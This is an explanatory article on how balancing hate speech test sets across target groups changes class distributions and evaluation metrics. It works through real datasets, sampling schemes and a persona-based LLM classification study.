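# Balancing hate speech test sets across target groups, and the cost to natural class distributions

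## What does it mean to balance a hate speech test set?

A hate speech classifier is a program that scores how likely a post is to be hateful. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every post that scores above it. A platform may then delete the flagged posts, hide them or pass them to a human moderator. To measure how well a classifier works, researchers run it on a test set, which consists of posts that people have labelled and that were not used to train it. They compare the flags with the labels and summarise the results in a few metrics.

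Those scores depend heavily on which posts are in the test set. Hate speech collections tend to have many posts about some groups and few about others, such as disabled people, so a classifier could miss nearly every attack on disabled people and still get a good overall score. Researchers usually address this by balancing the test set, which means picking or writing posts so that each target group (the group a post attacks or, if the post is not hateful, mentions) has the same number. They may also balance broader target categories, such as race, gender, religion and disability. But balancing the groups usually changes the share of hateful posts as well, and several common scores depend on that share.

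### Hateful, offensive and neutral posts

Many datasets sort posts into three classes. In an early example, *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) objected that earlier work had lumped hate speech together with ordinary swearing. They asked crowd workers to label each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither.

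*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar scheme with tighter definitions. A post is hateful if it promotes violence against a person or group, or directly attacks, abuses or threatens them, because of a perceived characteristic such as race or gender. It is offensive if it contains insults, threats or profanity but is not hateful. Everything else is neutral. For example, "I hate women" is hateful, while "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" is only offensive. "Greens are vermin" is also hateful, because the scheme counts political groups as targets.

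The line between hateful and offensive is hard to draw. Davidson and colleagues noticed that their coders treated racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but tended to see sexist ones as merely offensive. This keeps some posts about women out of the hateful class before anyone samples the data. There are similar doubts about *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a widely used dataset that labels each post with a class (hate, offensive or normal) and a target community. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a recheck of 597 test posts on which a classifier disagreed with the HateXplain labels. Two researchers judged 335 of them problematic, partly because the boundary between offensive and hateful was inconsistent. They looked only at disagreements, so this doesn't give an error rate for the whole test set, but 335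 is a lot of doubtful labels in a set of 1,922 posts.

A yes-or-no classifier needs two classes, so researchers using a dataset with a separate "offensive" label have to decide whether those posts count as hateful. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi, 2025) counts them as hateful. In the Davidson tweets, 5.8% are hate speech and 77.4% are offensive, so the merged "hateful" class is 83.2% of the data. It would have been 5.8% if the offensive tweets had been grouped with the non-hateful ones, as *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) does with HateXplain. Researchers also often study hate speech using datasets that label toxicity, a broader category that includes rudeness and insults that don't target a group.

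### Groups as rows, classes as columns

The effect of balancing is easiest to see in a table of the dataset, with a row for each target group and a column for each class. Civil Comments, a set of 1.8 million online comments, can be laid out this way because its annotators recorded which identities are mentioned in both toxic and non-toxic comments. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) gives the number of comments for each identity and the percentage that are non-toxic. The other figures here are calculated from those two, and a comment that mentions several identities counts in several rows.

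| Target group | Toxic | Non-toxic | All comments | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 3,379 | 13,782 | 17,161 | 19.7% |
| White people | 5,120 | 23,711 | 28,831 | 17.8% |
| Muslims | 3,186 | 18,137 | 21,323 | 14.9% |
| Men | 6,196 | 58,348 | 64,544 | 9.6% |
| Women | 5,031 | 50,017 | 55,048 | 9.1% |
| Christians | 2,275 | 38,422 | 40,697 | 5.6% |

A cell is one combination of group and class, such as toxic comments about Muslims. The number of comments varies by group, with almost four times as many about men as about Black people. The toxic share also varies, from 5.6% to 19.7%. Fixing one of these imbalances does not fix the other. If a researcher draws 1,000 comments at random from each group, the group totals are equal, but about 197 of the comments about Black people are toxic, compared with about 56 of those about Christians.

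Even when a test set has equal totals for groups and for classes, the share of hateful posts can differ between groups. Suppose it has 500 posts about women and 500 about disabled people, and half of the 1,000 posts are hateful. If 400 of the hateful posts are about women and 100 are about disabled people, then 80% of the posts about women are hateful, compared with 20% of those about disabled people.

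A milder case occurred in a real dataset. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) sampled posts to balance eight groups, then had people from inside and outside each group relabel them. In the finished dataset, which also includes versions of the posts with added conversational context, each group has between 690 and 1,029 posts. The toxic share ranges from 33.3% for posts about Jewish people to 48.1% for posts about Black people. There are more posts about Jewish people than about Asian people (828 against 690) but fewer toxic ones (roughly 276 against 311).

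Researchers can balance target groups and labels at once with equal-cell sampling, which means drawing the same number of posts for each combination of group and label (hateful or non-hateful). Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, did this for ten groups. They cut the twenty cells to the size of the smallest, which left 666 posts per cell and 13,320 in all, because the largest groups or the more common label might otherwise skew the scores. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, also balanced hateful and non-hateful posts, both overall and within each group, before they audited five commercial moderation services.

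Equal-group sampling is a looser design in which every group gets the same number of posts, and the researcher chooses what share of each group's posts are hateful. A share of 50% makes it the same as equal-cell sampling, but the share could also be 10% or 1%.

A reader cannot tell from the word "balanced" alone which of these designs a paper used, or which data it balanced. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, list "group balance" and "group-class balance" as two different treatments of training data, and their test sets have equal numbers of examples per group. *Adaptive Prompting* (2025) samples its training data uniformly over bias categories and labels but keeps the original, unbalanced test split. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection in fifteen African languages, does not balance its test sets but sets a minimum of 100 posts in each one for every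 class, though not for every target group.

Some datasets lack the labels needed to fill the table. Tonneau and colleagues asked annotators to name a target only when a tweet was hateful. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) asked annotators about groups only after they had marked a post as potentially offensive. An evaluator who wants harmless posts about disabled people from such a source has to go back and find them.

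### Three distributions under one name

Papers often describe an unbalanced test set as "natural". The word can mean two quite different things.

The corpus distribution is the mix of classes and groups in a dataset as its makers released it. Makers seldom collect posts at random, because hate speech is scarce and labelling costs money. Sap and colleagues took posts from offensive joke forums, white-supremacist sites and existing sets of abusive tweets, and their workers marked posts as offensive 44.8% of the time. According to a footnote in the same paper, under 4% of online content is toxic. Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for words from a list of hate terms. They found that 5% of the tweets were hateful, but that figure describes only tweets containing those words and could be far from the figure for Twitter as a whole.

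The other is platform prevalence, the share of all posts on a real platform that are hateful. Estimating it requires a representative sample, meaning posts drawn at random rather than selected using keywords or a classifier. Tonneau and colleagues drew one from the tweets of a single day in September 2022, and on average about 0.7% were hateful.

A balanced design differs from both because the evaluator chooses the mix, and that mix should not be expected to occur on a platform.

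Some papers treat the class ratio of their source corpus as the ratio found on social media. Abusaqer and colleagues describe a corpus of 451,709 posts as having the "natural class distributions found in social media environments". It is 17.8% hateful, around 25 times the Twitter average, but the corpus combines data from 18 sources, so that percentage depends on which datasets were merged. *From BERT to Qwen* (2025) reverses the labels and describes the same corpus as about 82% hateful, so at least one of the two accounts must be wrong. *SoftHateBench* (2026) attributes its uneven group counts to "natural frequency imbalances", although its material comes from earlier hate speech datasets. *THOS* (2023) is more careful. It used keyword searches to collect a rough balance of harmful and harmless tweets, and it warns that the result does not represent Twitter. When a paper "preserves the natural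 class distribution", it is therefore safest to assume only that it kept the ratio of its source corpus.

### The scores

Suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, of which 200 are hateful, and a classifier produces these results at its chosen threshold:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Non-hateful | 80 | 720 | 800 |

- Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags: 160 of 200, or 80%. One minus recall is the false-negative rate, here 20%.
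- The false-positive rate is the share of non-hateful posts that the classifier wrongly flags: 80 of 800, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful: 160 of 240, or about 67%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to about 0.73.

Hartmann and colleagues note that a high false-negative rate leaves users exposed to hate speech (under-moderation), while a high false-positive rate silences legitimate speech (over-moderation). In the table of groups and classes, a group's recall is calculated only from its hateful cell, and its false-positive rate only from its non-hateful cell. Precision and F1 use both cells, so they depend on how many posts the evaluator put in each.

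F1 scores need careful reading because papers also average them over all classes. The best classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained had an overall F1 of 0.90, but its precision on the hateful class was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51. The overall score was high because most of the tweets were in the offensive class, where the classifier did well.

All of these scores depend on the threshold. Two others, ROC AUC and average precision, use the classifier's ranking of posts and need no threshold. ROC AUC is the probability that a random hateful post gets a higher score than a random non-hateful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. In practice, it is calculated as the mean of the precision at each hateful post in the ranking.

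Six posts, sorted from highest to lowest score, might be hateful, non-hateful, hateful, and then three more non-hateful. The hateful post ranks higher in seven of the eight pairs of one hateful and one non-hateful post, so ROC AUC is 0.875. Precision is 1 at the first hateful post and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 0.83. Adding a duplicate beside each non-hateful post leaves ROC AUC at 0.875 but lowers average precision to 0.75, because average precision depends on how common hateful posts are.

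A classifier can rank posts well but still perform poorly at a particular threshold. Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, on ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset in which most of the hate is implicit. It had a respectable ROC AUC of 0.83, but at the threshold they used, it missed 75.4% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the non-hateful ones.

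### Why coverage and realism conflict

Measuring recall for a group takes a fair number of hateful posts about that group. If true recall is 80%, 666 posts give an estimate accurate to within about 3 percentage points, and 50 posts give one accurate to within about 11. With three posts, the estimate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A representative sample will not supply enough posts for each group. At a prevalence of 0.7%, 20,000 random tweets contain about 140 hateful ones. If one in a hundred of those attacked disabled people (an invented but not unreasonable figure), the sample would be expected to contain between one and two such tweets, and collecting 666 would mean labelling about 9.5 million tweets. For comparison, Tonneau and colleagues used 36 annotators to label 240,000.

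Corpora with more hate speech also yield too few examples for some groups if the test split keeps their proportions. Surana kept the 8% toxic share of Civil Comments in a test set of 20,000 comments, and only 83 of them mention Jewish people. Four of the eight groups in the results have fewer than 50 toxic comments, and the results leave out Hindus and atheists because each group has fewer than 50 comments of any kind. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) uses a proportional split of another corpus, Measuring Hate Speech. Of its 7,901 test comments, 47 target Muslims, 26 target Jews, three target Hindus and one targets Mormons. An equal-cell test set avoids these shortages, but half its posts are hateful, about seventy times the share in the random Twitter sample, so precision measured on it differs from what a moderator on Twitter would get.

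## Why do hate speech corpora cover some groups far more than others?

The scarcest cell limits the size of an equal-cell test set, so an evaluator needs to know which groups a corpus covers well. Coverage depends on where the corpus's makers looked for posts and what they asked the annotators. Sap and colleagues documented both steps for the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which they published with *Social Bias Frames*, so it is a useful example.

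### The Social Bias Inference Corpus

SBIC has 44,671 English posts. Sap and colleagues took them from places where they expected to find biased content.

| Source | Posts |
|---|---|
| Three existing sets of toxic or abusive tweets | 16,688 |
| Three Reddit forums for offensive jokes | 13,934 |
| Gab and Stormfront, two sites with white-supremacist and neo-Nazi communities | 7,731 |
| r/Incels and r/MensRights, which the paper lists as banned Reddit forums | 4,308 |
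| Reddit posts that may contain microaggressions (subtle slights) | 2,011 |

These choices determine much of the mix of targets in advance. Nearly one post in ten comes from two forums that Sap and colleagues picked for their hostility to women, while they picked no source for its hostility to disabled or old people.

Three crowd workers from the US and Canada then labelled each post. They answered these questions in order:

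1. Could the post be offensive to anyone? (yes, maybe or no)
2. Did the author mean to offend?
3. Does the post have sexual content?
4. Does it offend a group, or only an individual?
5. Which group?
6. What stereotype about that group does it imply?
7. Does the author seem to belong to the group?

Workers who answered "no" to the first question skipped the questions about groups. Those who reached question 5 could tick a group on a list or type in their own, and together they named 1,414 groups. Workers agreed on the exact group 80.2% of the time.

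The dataset sorts these groups into seven categories, which *Social Bias Probing* (2023) lists as gender, race, culture, disabilities, victim, social and body. According to Sap and colleagues, the three largest are gender (with sexuality), race and culture. Their breakdown by source gives percentages for only those three, so an evaluator has to calculate the share for disability from the data. Muslims and Jews come under culture, so religion has no category of its own. For a study of bias in language models, *Social Bias Probing* redefined culture as religion, widened race to include nationalities, and dropped the victim, social and body categories because they were hard to match to its list of identities. Anyone balancing SBIC over race, gender, religion and disability has to make similar decisions.

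The split sizes are also easy to misread. Sap and colleagues describe a split of 75% training, 12.5% development and 12.5% test data, with no post in more than one part. Their released files have 112,900 training rows, 16,738 validation rows and 17,501 test rows, but these 147,139 rows are annotations, not posts. Most posts take up three or more rows, so an evaluator who samples rows without first merging them can draw the same post several times.

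### Harmless posts seldom have a target label

Because of the order of the questions in SBIC, nobody records that a post is about disabled people if all three workers consider it harmless.

Some non-offensive posts in SBIC do have a group label, but they are not typical mentions of the group. When Sap and colleagues prepared the test data, they counted "maybe" as "yes" and averaged the workers' answers. If one worker answered "maybe" and two answered "no", the post is non-offensive overall but can still have the group that the first worker named. The labelled posts in the non-hateful cells are therefore ones that at least one worker thought might be offensive, and a classifier would probably produce more false positives on them than on ordinary mentions of the same group.

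The Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 posts from Gab, has the same gap. Its annotators named targets only for hateful posts. In *Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) wanted to test a classifier on it that predicts which group a comment is about, so they had to drop every post without a target label, leaving 7,801.

They trained the classifier on Measuring Hate Speech, a corpus of comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter that handles targets differently. Its annotators recorded whether each comment was "directed at or about" people of a certain race, religion, gender and so on, even if the comment was supportive. The corpus therefore has group labels for both hateful and non-hateful comments. Dataset makers can also add such labels later, as BenjaminOcampo did in *ISHate*, a dataset of implicit and subtle hate. Its target column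 now includes the groups that non-hateful messages address without attacking.

Without such labels, an evaluator has to assign non-hateful posts to groups by what the posts mention. The easiest way is to search for words from a list. Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, a review of hate speech datasets, using a list that covered eleven target categories. When they checked 33 posts by hand, the category was right in 21. They could not tell how many posts the list missed.

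Word lists can also consistently overcount or undercount a particular group. By this method, 9% of the hateful posts in 15 well-known datasets concern disability, the same share as race, even though few datasets set out to cover disability. A likely explanation is that people use words for intellectual disability as general insults, so a post can contain such a word but attack someone else.

A trained classifier could replace the word list, but it is likely to be weakest on the groups that most need it. When Sachdeva and colleagues applied their classifier to the Gab posts, its F1 was 0.78 for sexual orientation and 0.24 for disability. All of those posts were hateful, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would sort harmless ones. Having people relabel the non-hateful posts is the safest option, but also the most expensive.

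### Measuring the unevenness

HateXplain covers target groups very unevenly. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating hate speech data with language models, reports that HateXplain's three most frequent groups account for 44.4% of the labelled posts and its ten least frequent for 2.7%. It puts the ratio of the largest group to the smallest at 894:1. Since HateXplain has only 20,148 posts, the smallest group can have no more than 22.

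Zhang and colleagues give a ratio of 12:1 between the largest and smallest of the 39 groups in Measuring Hate Speech. This is hard to reconcile with the proportional test split of the same corpus described earlier, in which 47 comments target Muslims and one targets Mormons. Several annotators labelled each comment, so the counts depend on how many of them must name a group before the comment counts towards it, and the two papers may have used different rules. The ratio also depends heavily on the size of the smallest group. Measuring Hate Speech is probably the more even of the two corpora, but the 12:1 figure does not mean it has enough posts for every group.

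Merging datasets doesn't necessarily make coverage more even. *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* (Evans, Moniz and Coheur, 2024) combines nine datasets into 202,140 entries. About 85% of these have no target category, either because they are unbiased or because the source didn't record one. The table's last column is calculated from the 29,342 entries that do have a category.

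| Target category | Entries | Share of all entries | Share of entries with a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10,613 | 5.25% | 36.2% |
| Gender | 8,615 | 4.26% | 29.4% |
| Religion | 3,147 | 1.56% | 10.7% |
| Profession | 1,855 | 0.92% | 6.3% |
| Sexual orientation | 1,854 | 0.92% | 6.3% |
| Disability | 1,575 | 0.78% | 5.4% |
| Gender identity | 1,132 | 0.56% | 3.9% |
| Nationality | 528 | 0.26% | 1.8% |
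| Age | 23 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Disability accounts for under 1% of all entries in the collection, but over 5% of those with a category. The first figure is low partly because most entries have no category. The shares also depend on how the categories are defined. Evans and colleagues put immigrants and refugees under race, which makes the race category larger and the nationality category smaller than they would be if immigrants were counted by national origin.

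A nearly empty category, such as age, can pull down a classifier's overall score. Evans and colleagues trained a classifier to sort entries into these nine categories plus two more, one for unbiased entries and one for biased entries without a category. A tenth of the data went into the test set, which would leave about two entries for age, and the F1 for age was zero in every run. When they removed the category, their best overall F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.68. Nearly all of that improvement came from no longer counting the zero, since averaging the original scores over the other ten classes would have given about 0.67.

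### What the systematic review found

Yu and colleagues surveyed the whole field. They followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for systematic reviews, and searched three academic databases for papers published up to March 2022. Of the 2,533 papers their search returned, 341 introduced new datasets of hateful communication, which they define to include offensive language and cyberbullying. These papers contributed 492 datasets. For each one, the reviewers recorded which targets the paper named in its definition of hate or took steps to include in the data.

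About 64% of the datasets had at least one specific target. Race was the most common category, in 38% of all datasets, followed by gender (35%), religion (32%), sexuality (22%) and political affiliation (19%). Age, body image, social class and disability were rare. Since 2017, newer datasets have tended to include more targets.

These percentages are shares of datasets, not of posts. A dataset counts as covering disability if its paper mentions disability even once in its definition of hate speech, even if the data contain hardly any posts about disabled people. The shortage of posts could therefore be worse than the percentages suggest.

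The reviewers examined 15 widely cited English datasets closely. They compared the targets in each paper's definition with those its makers had labelled, sampled for or analysed, and the two matched in only three datasets. In seven, the definition named targets that the makers did not track. Often the instructions told annotators that hate speech attacks people for their race or religion, but the annotators only had to mark each post as hateful or not. Two datasets tracked targets that the definition did not include. In one of these, the makers set out to study hostility to immigrants, found many posts about politicians and added politicians as a target. The remaining three had no declared targets.

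Next, Yu and colleagues searched the hateful posts with their word list. In the datasets with declared targets, they found undeclared categories that each made up 1% to 16% of the hateful posts. Targets that a paper defined but did not track were often scarce or missing. Yu and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on hate towards women could in practice detect opposition to left-wing ideology, if the two occur together in the data. The percentages are unreliable because the word list is error-prone and the 15 datasets were a convenience sample. The comparison of definitions with procedures is more reliable, since three researchers read the papers and discussed their differences until they agreed.

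Someone building a balanced test set needs to count the posts in each dataset, because a paper's list of protected groups is a poor guide to which cells its dataset can fill.

### Where the imbalance comes from

Keyword searches are one major cause of this uneven coverage. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared six popular datasets and found that none used purely random sampling. Some dataset creators began with a random sample and then raised the share of abuse, for instance by adding posts from users a site had blocked for personal attacks. Others started from topics or search terms they expected to attract abuse, so their choices largely determined which groups appeared as targets.

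The best-known example of the second approach is a dataset that Waseem and Hovy released in 2016. According to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), they searched Twitter for seventeen terms, collected about 130,000 tweets and labelled 16,849 of them as racist, sexist or neither. Most of the sexist tweets concern debates over an Australian TV show, and most of the racist ones are anti-Muslim, so the label "racism" covers a much narrower set of targets than its name suggests.

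Wiegand and colleagues showed that a classifier can learn the topic instead of the abuse. In the Waseem and Hovy data, words such as "commentator", "football" and "announcer" appear almost only in abusive tweets, because many of the sexist ones are about women commenting on sport. A classifier trained on this dataset flagged 70% of 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport", although at most 5% of the 500 were abusive. When they removed 25 topic words from the dataset before training and testing, F1 fell from 80.5% to 74.7%. So even if an evaluator draws as many posts about women as about any other group, recall for women may reflect how well the classifier handles posts about women commenting on sport.

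Collecting posts by searching for abuse also yields few harmless mentions of a target group. In another dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined, the word "Jew" occurs 256 times, almost 80% of them in abusive posts. That leaves roughly 50 mentions that could serve as non-hateful examples for this group in a balanced test set.

The choice of platform also matters. About 55% of the datasets in the review by Yu and colleagues use Twitter, and 252 of the 341 papers draw on a single platform. Yu and colleagues searched 15 datasets with their word list, including one from Gab and one from Reddit that a single research team had collected. In the Gab dataset, 21% of the hateful posts mentioned race and 18% mentioned gender, compared with 5% and 35% in the Reddit dataset. The word list's errors affect both results, and the choice of forums within Reddit could explain part of the difference, but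 the difference is large for two datasets from one team.

A few prolific authors can also supply most of the posts about a group. Wiegand and colleagues found that two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data, and that a single account wrote 99% of the racist ones, 1,915 tweets in all. Recall on those tweets measures how well a classifier recognises one person's style and favourite subjects. The margins of error given earlier for 666 posts assume independent posts, so they would be far too narrow here. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author.

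A corpus that relies on one account can also lose most of a class if that account is suspended. Waseem and Hovy shared tweet identifiers, not text, so later users have to fetch the tweets from Twitter. When Evans and colleagues tried, only 12 of the 1,970 racist tweets were still available, and 1,920 of the missing ones belonged to suspended users. That is so close to the 1,915 from the one account that its suspension probably removed nearly the whole class. Evans and colleagues kept the dataset for gender only. Across the three Twitter datasets they checked, 45.6% of the tweets were gone. Moderation removes hateful accounts in particular, so a corpus shared as identifiers can lose its hateful examples fastest.

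Researchers' interests also affect which groups get datasets of their own. Researchers at US institutions contributed to 27% of the datasets in the review, and 61% are in English. Race is the most frequent target category in English, German, Portuguese and Italian datasets, gender in Spanish and French, and religion in Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian. Yu and colleagues suggest that these differences may reflect local culture and politics. They could come from what people post in those languages or from what local researchers consider urgent, and the review cannot separate the two.

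Some groups must have more posts partly because people attack them more, but this may not fully explain the difference. A small religious minority may receive few hateful posts in total even if each member is at high risk. Sap and colleagues note that the three largest categories in SBIC match the kinds of discrimination that people in the US experience, and cite a 2017 report. But such a report doesn't count online posts, and Sap and colleagues chose sources known for misogyny and white supremacism, which would have put gender and race near the top anyway. To learn how often people on a platform attack each group, researchers need a random sample of its posts, like the one Tonneau and colleagues drew from Twitter.

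## How is an existing corpus rebalanced across target groups?

An evaluator with an uneven corpus can sample fewer posts about the large groups, or keep every post and give more weight to those about the small groups. Before doing either, the evaluator assigns each post to a group, decides what to do with posts that attack several groups, counts the posts in each cell and chooses what share of the test set each cell should have.

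An invented corpus of 10,000 posts will serve as the running example. It is 27% hateful overall.

| Target category | Hateful | Non-hateful | All posts | Hateful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1,200 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 30% |
| Gender | 900 | 3,100 | 4,000 | 22.5% |
| Religion | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 33.3% |
| Disability | 100 | 400 | 500 | 20% |

### Filling in the table

Annotators who type in targets freely will use several names for one group. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, combined datasets in which the same people appear as "Caucasian" and "white people". One researcher standardized the most common labels in each dataset by hand, then placed each in a broader group, so that "trans men" went under LGBTQ+ people. Muslims and Arabs became a single group because the hateful posts often treated them as one. Working from the most common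 labels saves time, but a group that annotators describe in many ways could lose the posts with its less common labels.

Software can do some of this matching. For *Adaptive Prompting*, a paper on choosing prompts for bias detection, researchers matched the target labels in two parts of CobraFrames, a dataset of statements with a described speaker, listener and setting. They turned each label into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and replaced it with the closest label from the other part. They checked several matches by hand and dropped groups with fewer than five posts. This method always finds a closest label, even when no label fits well, so an evaluator should check the weakest matches in particular.

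The evaluator also has to choose how broad the categories are, because a test set that is balanced across categories can still be unbalanced across the groups inside them. Suppose 960 of the 1,200 hateful posts about race in the invented corpus attack Black people and 24 attack Native Americans. A random sample of 100 of the 1,200 would contain about 80 posts attacking Black people and about two attacking Native Americans.

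Some posts attack several groups at once, and there is no neutral way to count them. Yoder and colleagues put a post about Chinese women in both the Asian and the women's corpus. This keeps both targets, but the two groups then share posts, so their scores are not independent. Debevc and colleagues, whose test set comes from the same source, used a priority order to give each post one primary group, which keeps the groups separate but omits the post's other targets. An evaluator could also split each post's weight between its groups, or drop these posts and never test attacks on, say, Muslim women.

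Non-hateful posts are harder to assign to a group because many have no target label. Yoder and colleagues allowed non-hateful posts into a group's corpus if they had a matching label or no target label. Some of the non-hateful posts in the women's corpus may therefore have nothing to do with women. A false-positive rate calculated from them partly measures how the classifier treats ordinary posts, and could miss a tendency to flag any mention of women.

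Reading a few posts from each cell before counting can reveal labeling errors. In the release of SBIC used for *Adaptive Prompting*, the label for biased implications seemed to be reversed, with 1 for unbiased posts and 0 for biased ones, so the researchers switched it. An evaluator who missed this would fill every hateful cell with harmless posts.

Some groups may be too rare to keep. HateXplain's smallest group has at most 22 posts, so equal-cell sampling over all its groups would leave no more than 11 posts per cell. Leaving out the ten rarest groups, which Zhang and colleagues put at 2.7% of the labelled posts, would remove little data and allow much larger cells. But the test would not measure performance on those groups, and results for other groups are a poor substitute. When Yoder and colleagues trained a classifier on posts about Jews, its F1 was 0.80 on other posts about Jews and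 0.14 on posts about women.

### Cutting the corpus down

After counting the cells, the evaluator can sample posts in several ways. The table shows what remains of the invented corpus under each method, with hateful posts before the slash and non-hateful posts after it. Some figures are rounded.

| Scheme | Race | Gender | Religion | Disability | Total | Hateful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
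| Equal classes only | 1,200 / 1,036 | 900 / 1,147 | 500 / 370 | 100 / 148 | 5,400 | 50% |
| Equal cells | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 800 | 50% |
| Equal groups, each at its own hateful share | 150 / 350 | 113 / 387 | 167 / 333 | 100 / 400 | 2,000 | 26.5% |
| Equal groups, all at 27% hateful | 100 / 270 | 100 / 270 | 100 / 270 | 100 / 270 | 1,480 | 27% |

Papers often call a dataset balanced merely because it has as many hateful posts as non-hateful ones. Abusaqer and colleagues kept all 80,250 hateful posts in their corpus and drew the same number from its 371,452 non-hateful posts, discarding the other 291,202. *Empirical Evaluation of Public Hatespeech Datasets* (Jaf and Barakat, 2024) did the same to ten public datasets before training and testing a classifier on them. A dataset from Gab shrank from 27,546 posts to 4,696.

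Neither paper accounted for target groups, and this kind of balancing does not help rare ones. In the invented corpus, posts about disability fall from 5% of the total to 4.6%, because the evaluator discards 252 of the 400 that are non-hateful.

Jaf and Barakat's figures also show why distinct comments should be counted before balancing. They list 126,645 entries for Measuring Hate Speech, more than three times the 39,565 comments that Yoder and colleagues report. They almost certainly counted annotations rather than comments, as in the SBIC files, so the same comment could appear in their balanced data with both labels.

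**Equal cells.** *Balancing out Bias* (2021), a paper on training fairer classifiers, formally defines a scheme in which each cell, or combination of group and class, makes up 1/(number of groups × number of classes) of the data and no post appears twice. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) applies the same rule to languages instead of target groups. To make the training sets comparable, each has about 4,500 hateful posts, the smallest count among the languages, and the same number of non-hateful posts.

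The invented corpus has only 100 hateful posts about disability, so the evaluator cuts each of the eight cells to 100 posts. This discards 92% of the corpus, including 1,100 of the 1,200 hateful posts about race. If true recall is 80%, the margin of error for recall on hateful posts about race grows from about 2 percentage points to about 8. The margin for disability stays at about 8.

The evaluator can also make the groups equal in size and let each keep its own hateful share. Disability is the smallest group, with 500 posts, so the evaluator draws 500 posts at random from each group. This keeps every post about disability and more than twice as many posts overall as equal-cell sampling. But a third of the posts about religion are hateful, compared with a fifth of those about disability, and that difference affects any comparison of precision or F1 between the two groups.

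To give every target group the same number of posts and the same share of hateful posts, the evaluator first chooses that share, *p*. A group can supply at most *hateful posts / p* posts before its hateful posts run out, and at most *non-hateful posts / (1 − p)* before its non-hateful posts run out. The number of posts to draw from each group is the smallest of these figures across all groups.

If every group keeps the corpus-wide hateful share of 27%, disability's 100 hateful posts are enough for a sample of 370 (100 / 0.27), and its 400 non-hateful posts are enough for 548 (400 / 0.73). The limit is therefore 370 posts per group, or about 1,480 in total. At a hateful share of 10%, the non-hateful posts run out first and the limit rises to 444 per group, but only 44 of those are hateful, too few to measure recall well.

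The best hateful share for this corpus is 20%, which the disability group already has. This leaves 500 posts per group and 2,000 in all, of which 400 are hateful. Equal-cell sampling leaves the same number of hateful posts but only a quarter as many non-hateful ones. An evaluator who mainly wants recall and false-positive rates for each group therefore has little reason to prefer a 50% share.

All of these schemes involve chance. Equal-cell sampling uses one in twelve of the hateful posts about race, and a different draw would give a slightly different score. Evaluators can repeat the draw many times and average the results, which uses more of the corpus. However, the spread between draws is a misleading measure of uncertainty, because all 100 hateful posts about disability appear in every draw. Recall for disability will therefore not vary, even though it is calculated from the group with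 the fewest hateful posts in the corpus.

### A real case: ten groups at 666 posts per cell

Debevc and colleagues describe equal-cell sampling in unusual detail. They were testing whether asking a language model to adopt a political persona changes how it classifies hate speech. They started from Yoder and colleagues' corpora, kept ten groups and cut each cell to 666 posts. They filled each cell with single-target posts first and added posts with several targets only when those ran out. The resulting 13,320 posts probably include fewer attacks on several groups at once than the source did.

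They then tested eight open-weight models from 2025, four Gemma 3 models from Google and four Qwen 3 models from Alibaba. They gave each model every post with the name of its group and asked whether the post was hate speech against that group. The table shows the results without a persona. The second column averages ROC AUC over the eight models, and the other columns are for the largest Gemma model, which had the highest F1 for every group except women. The false-positive rates and three of the averages are calculated from the published scores.

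| Target group | Mean ROC AUC | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 67% |
| Christians | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 25% |
| Latinx people | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 47% |
| Men | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 38% |
| Jews | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 54% |
| Asian people | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 43% |
| Muslims | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 50% |
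| White people | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 52% |
| Black people | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 63% |
| Women | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 46% |

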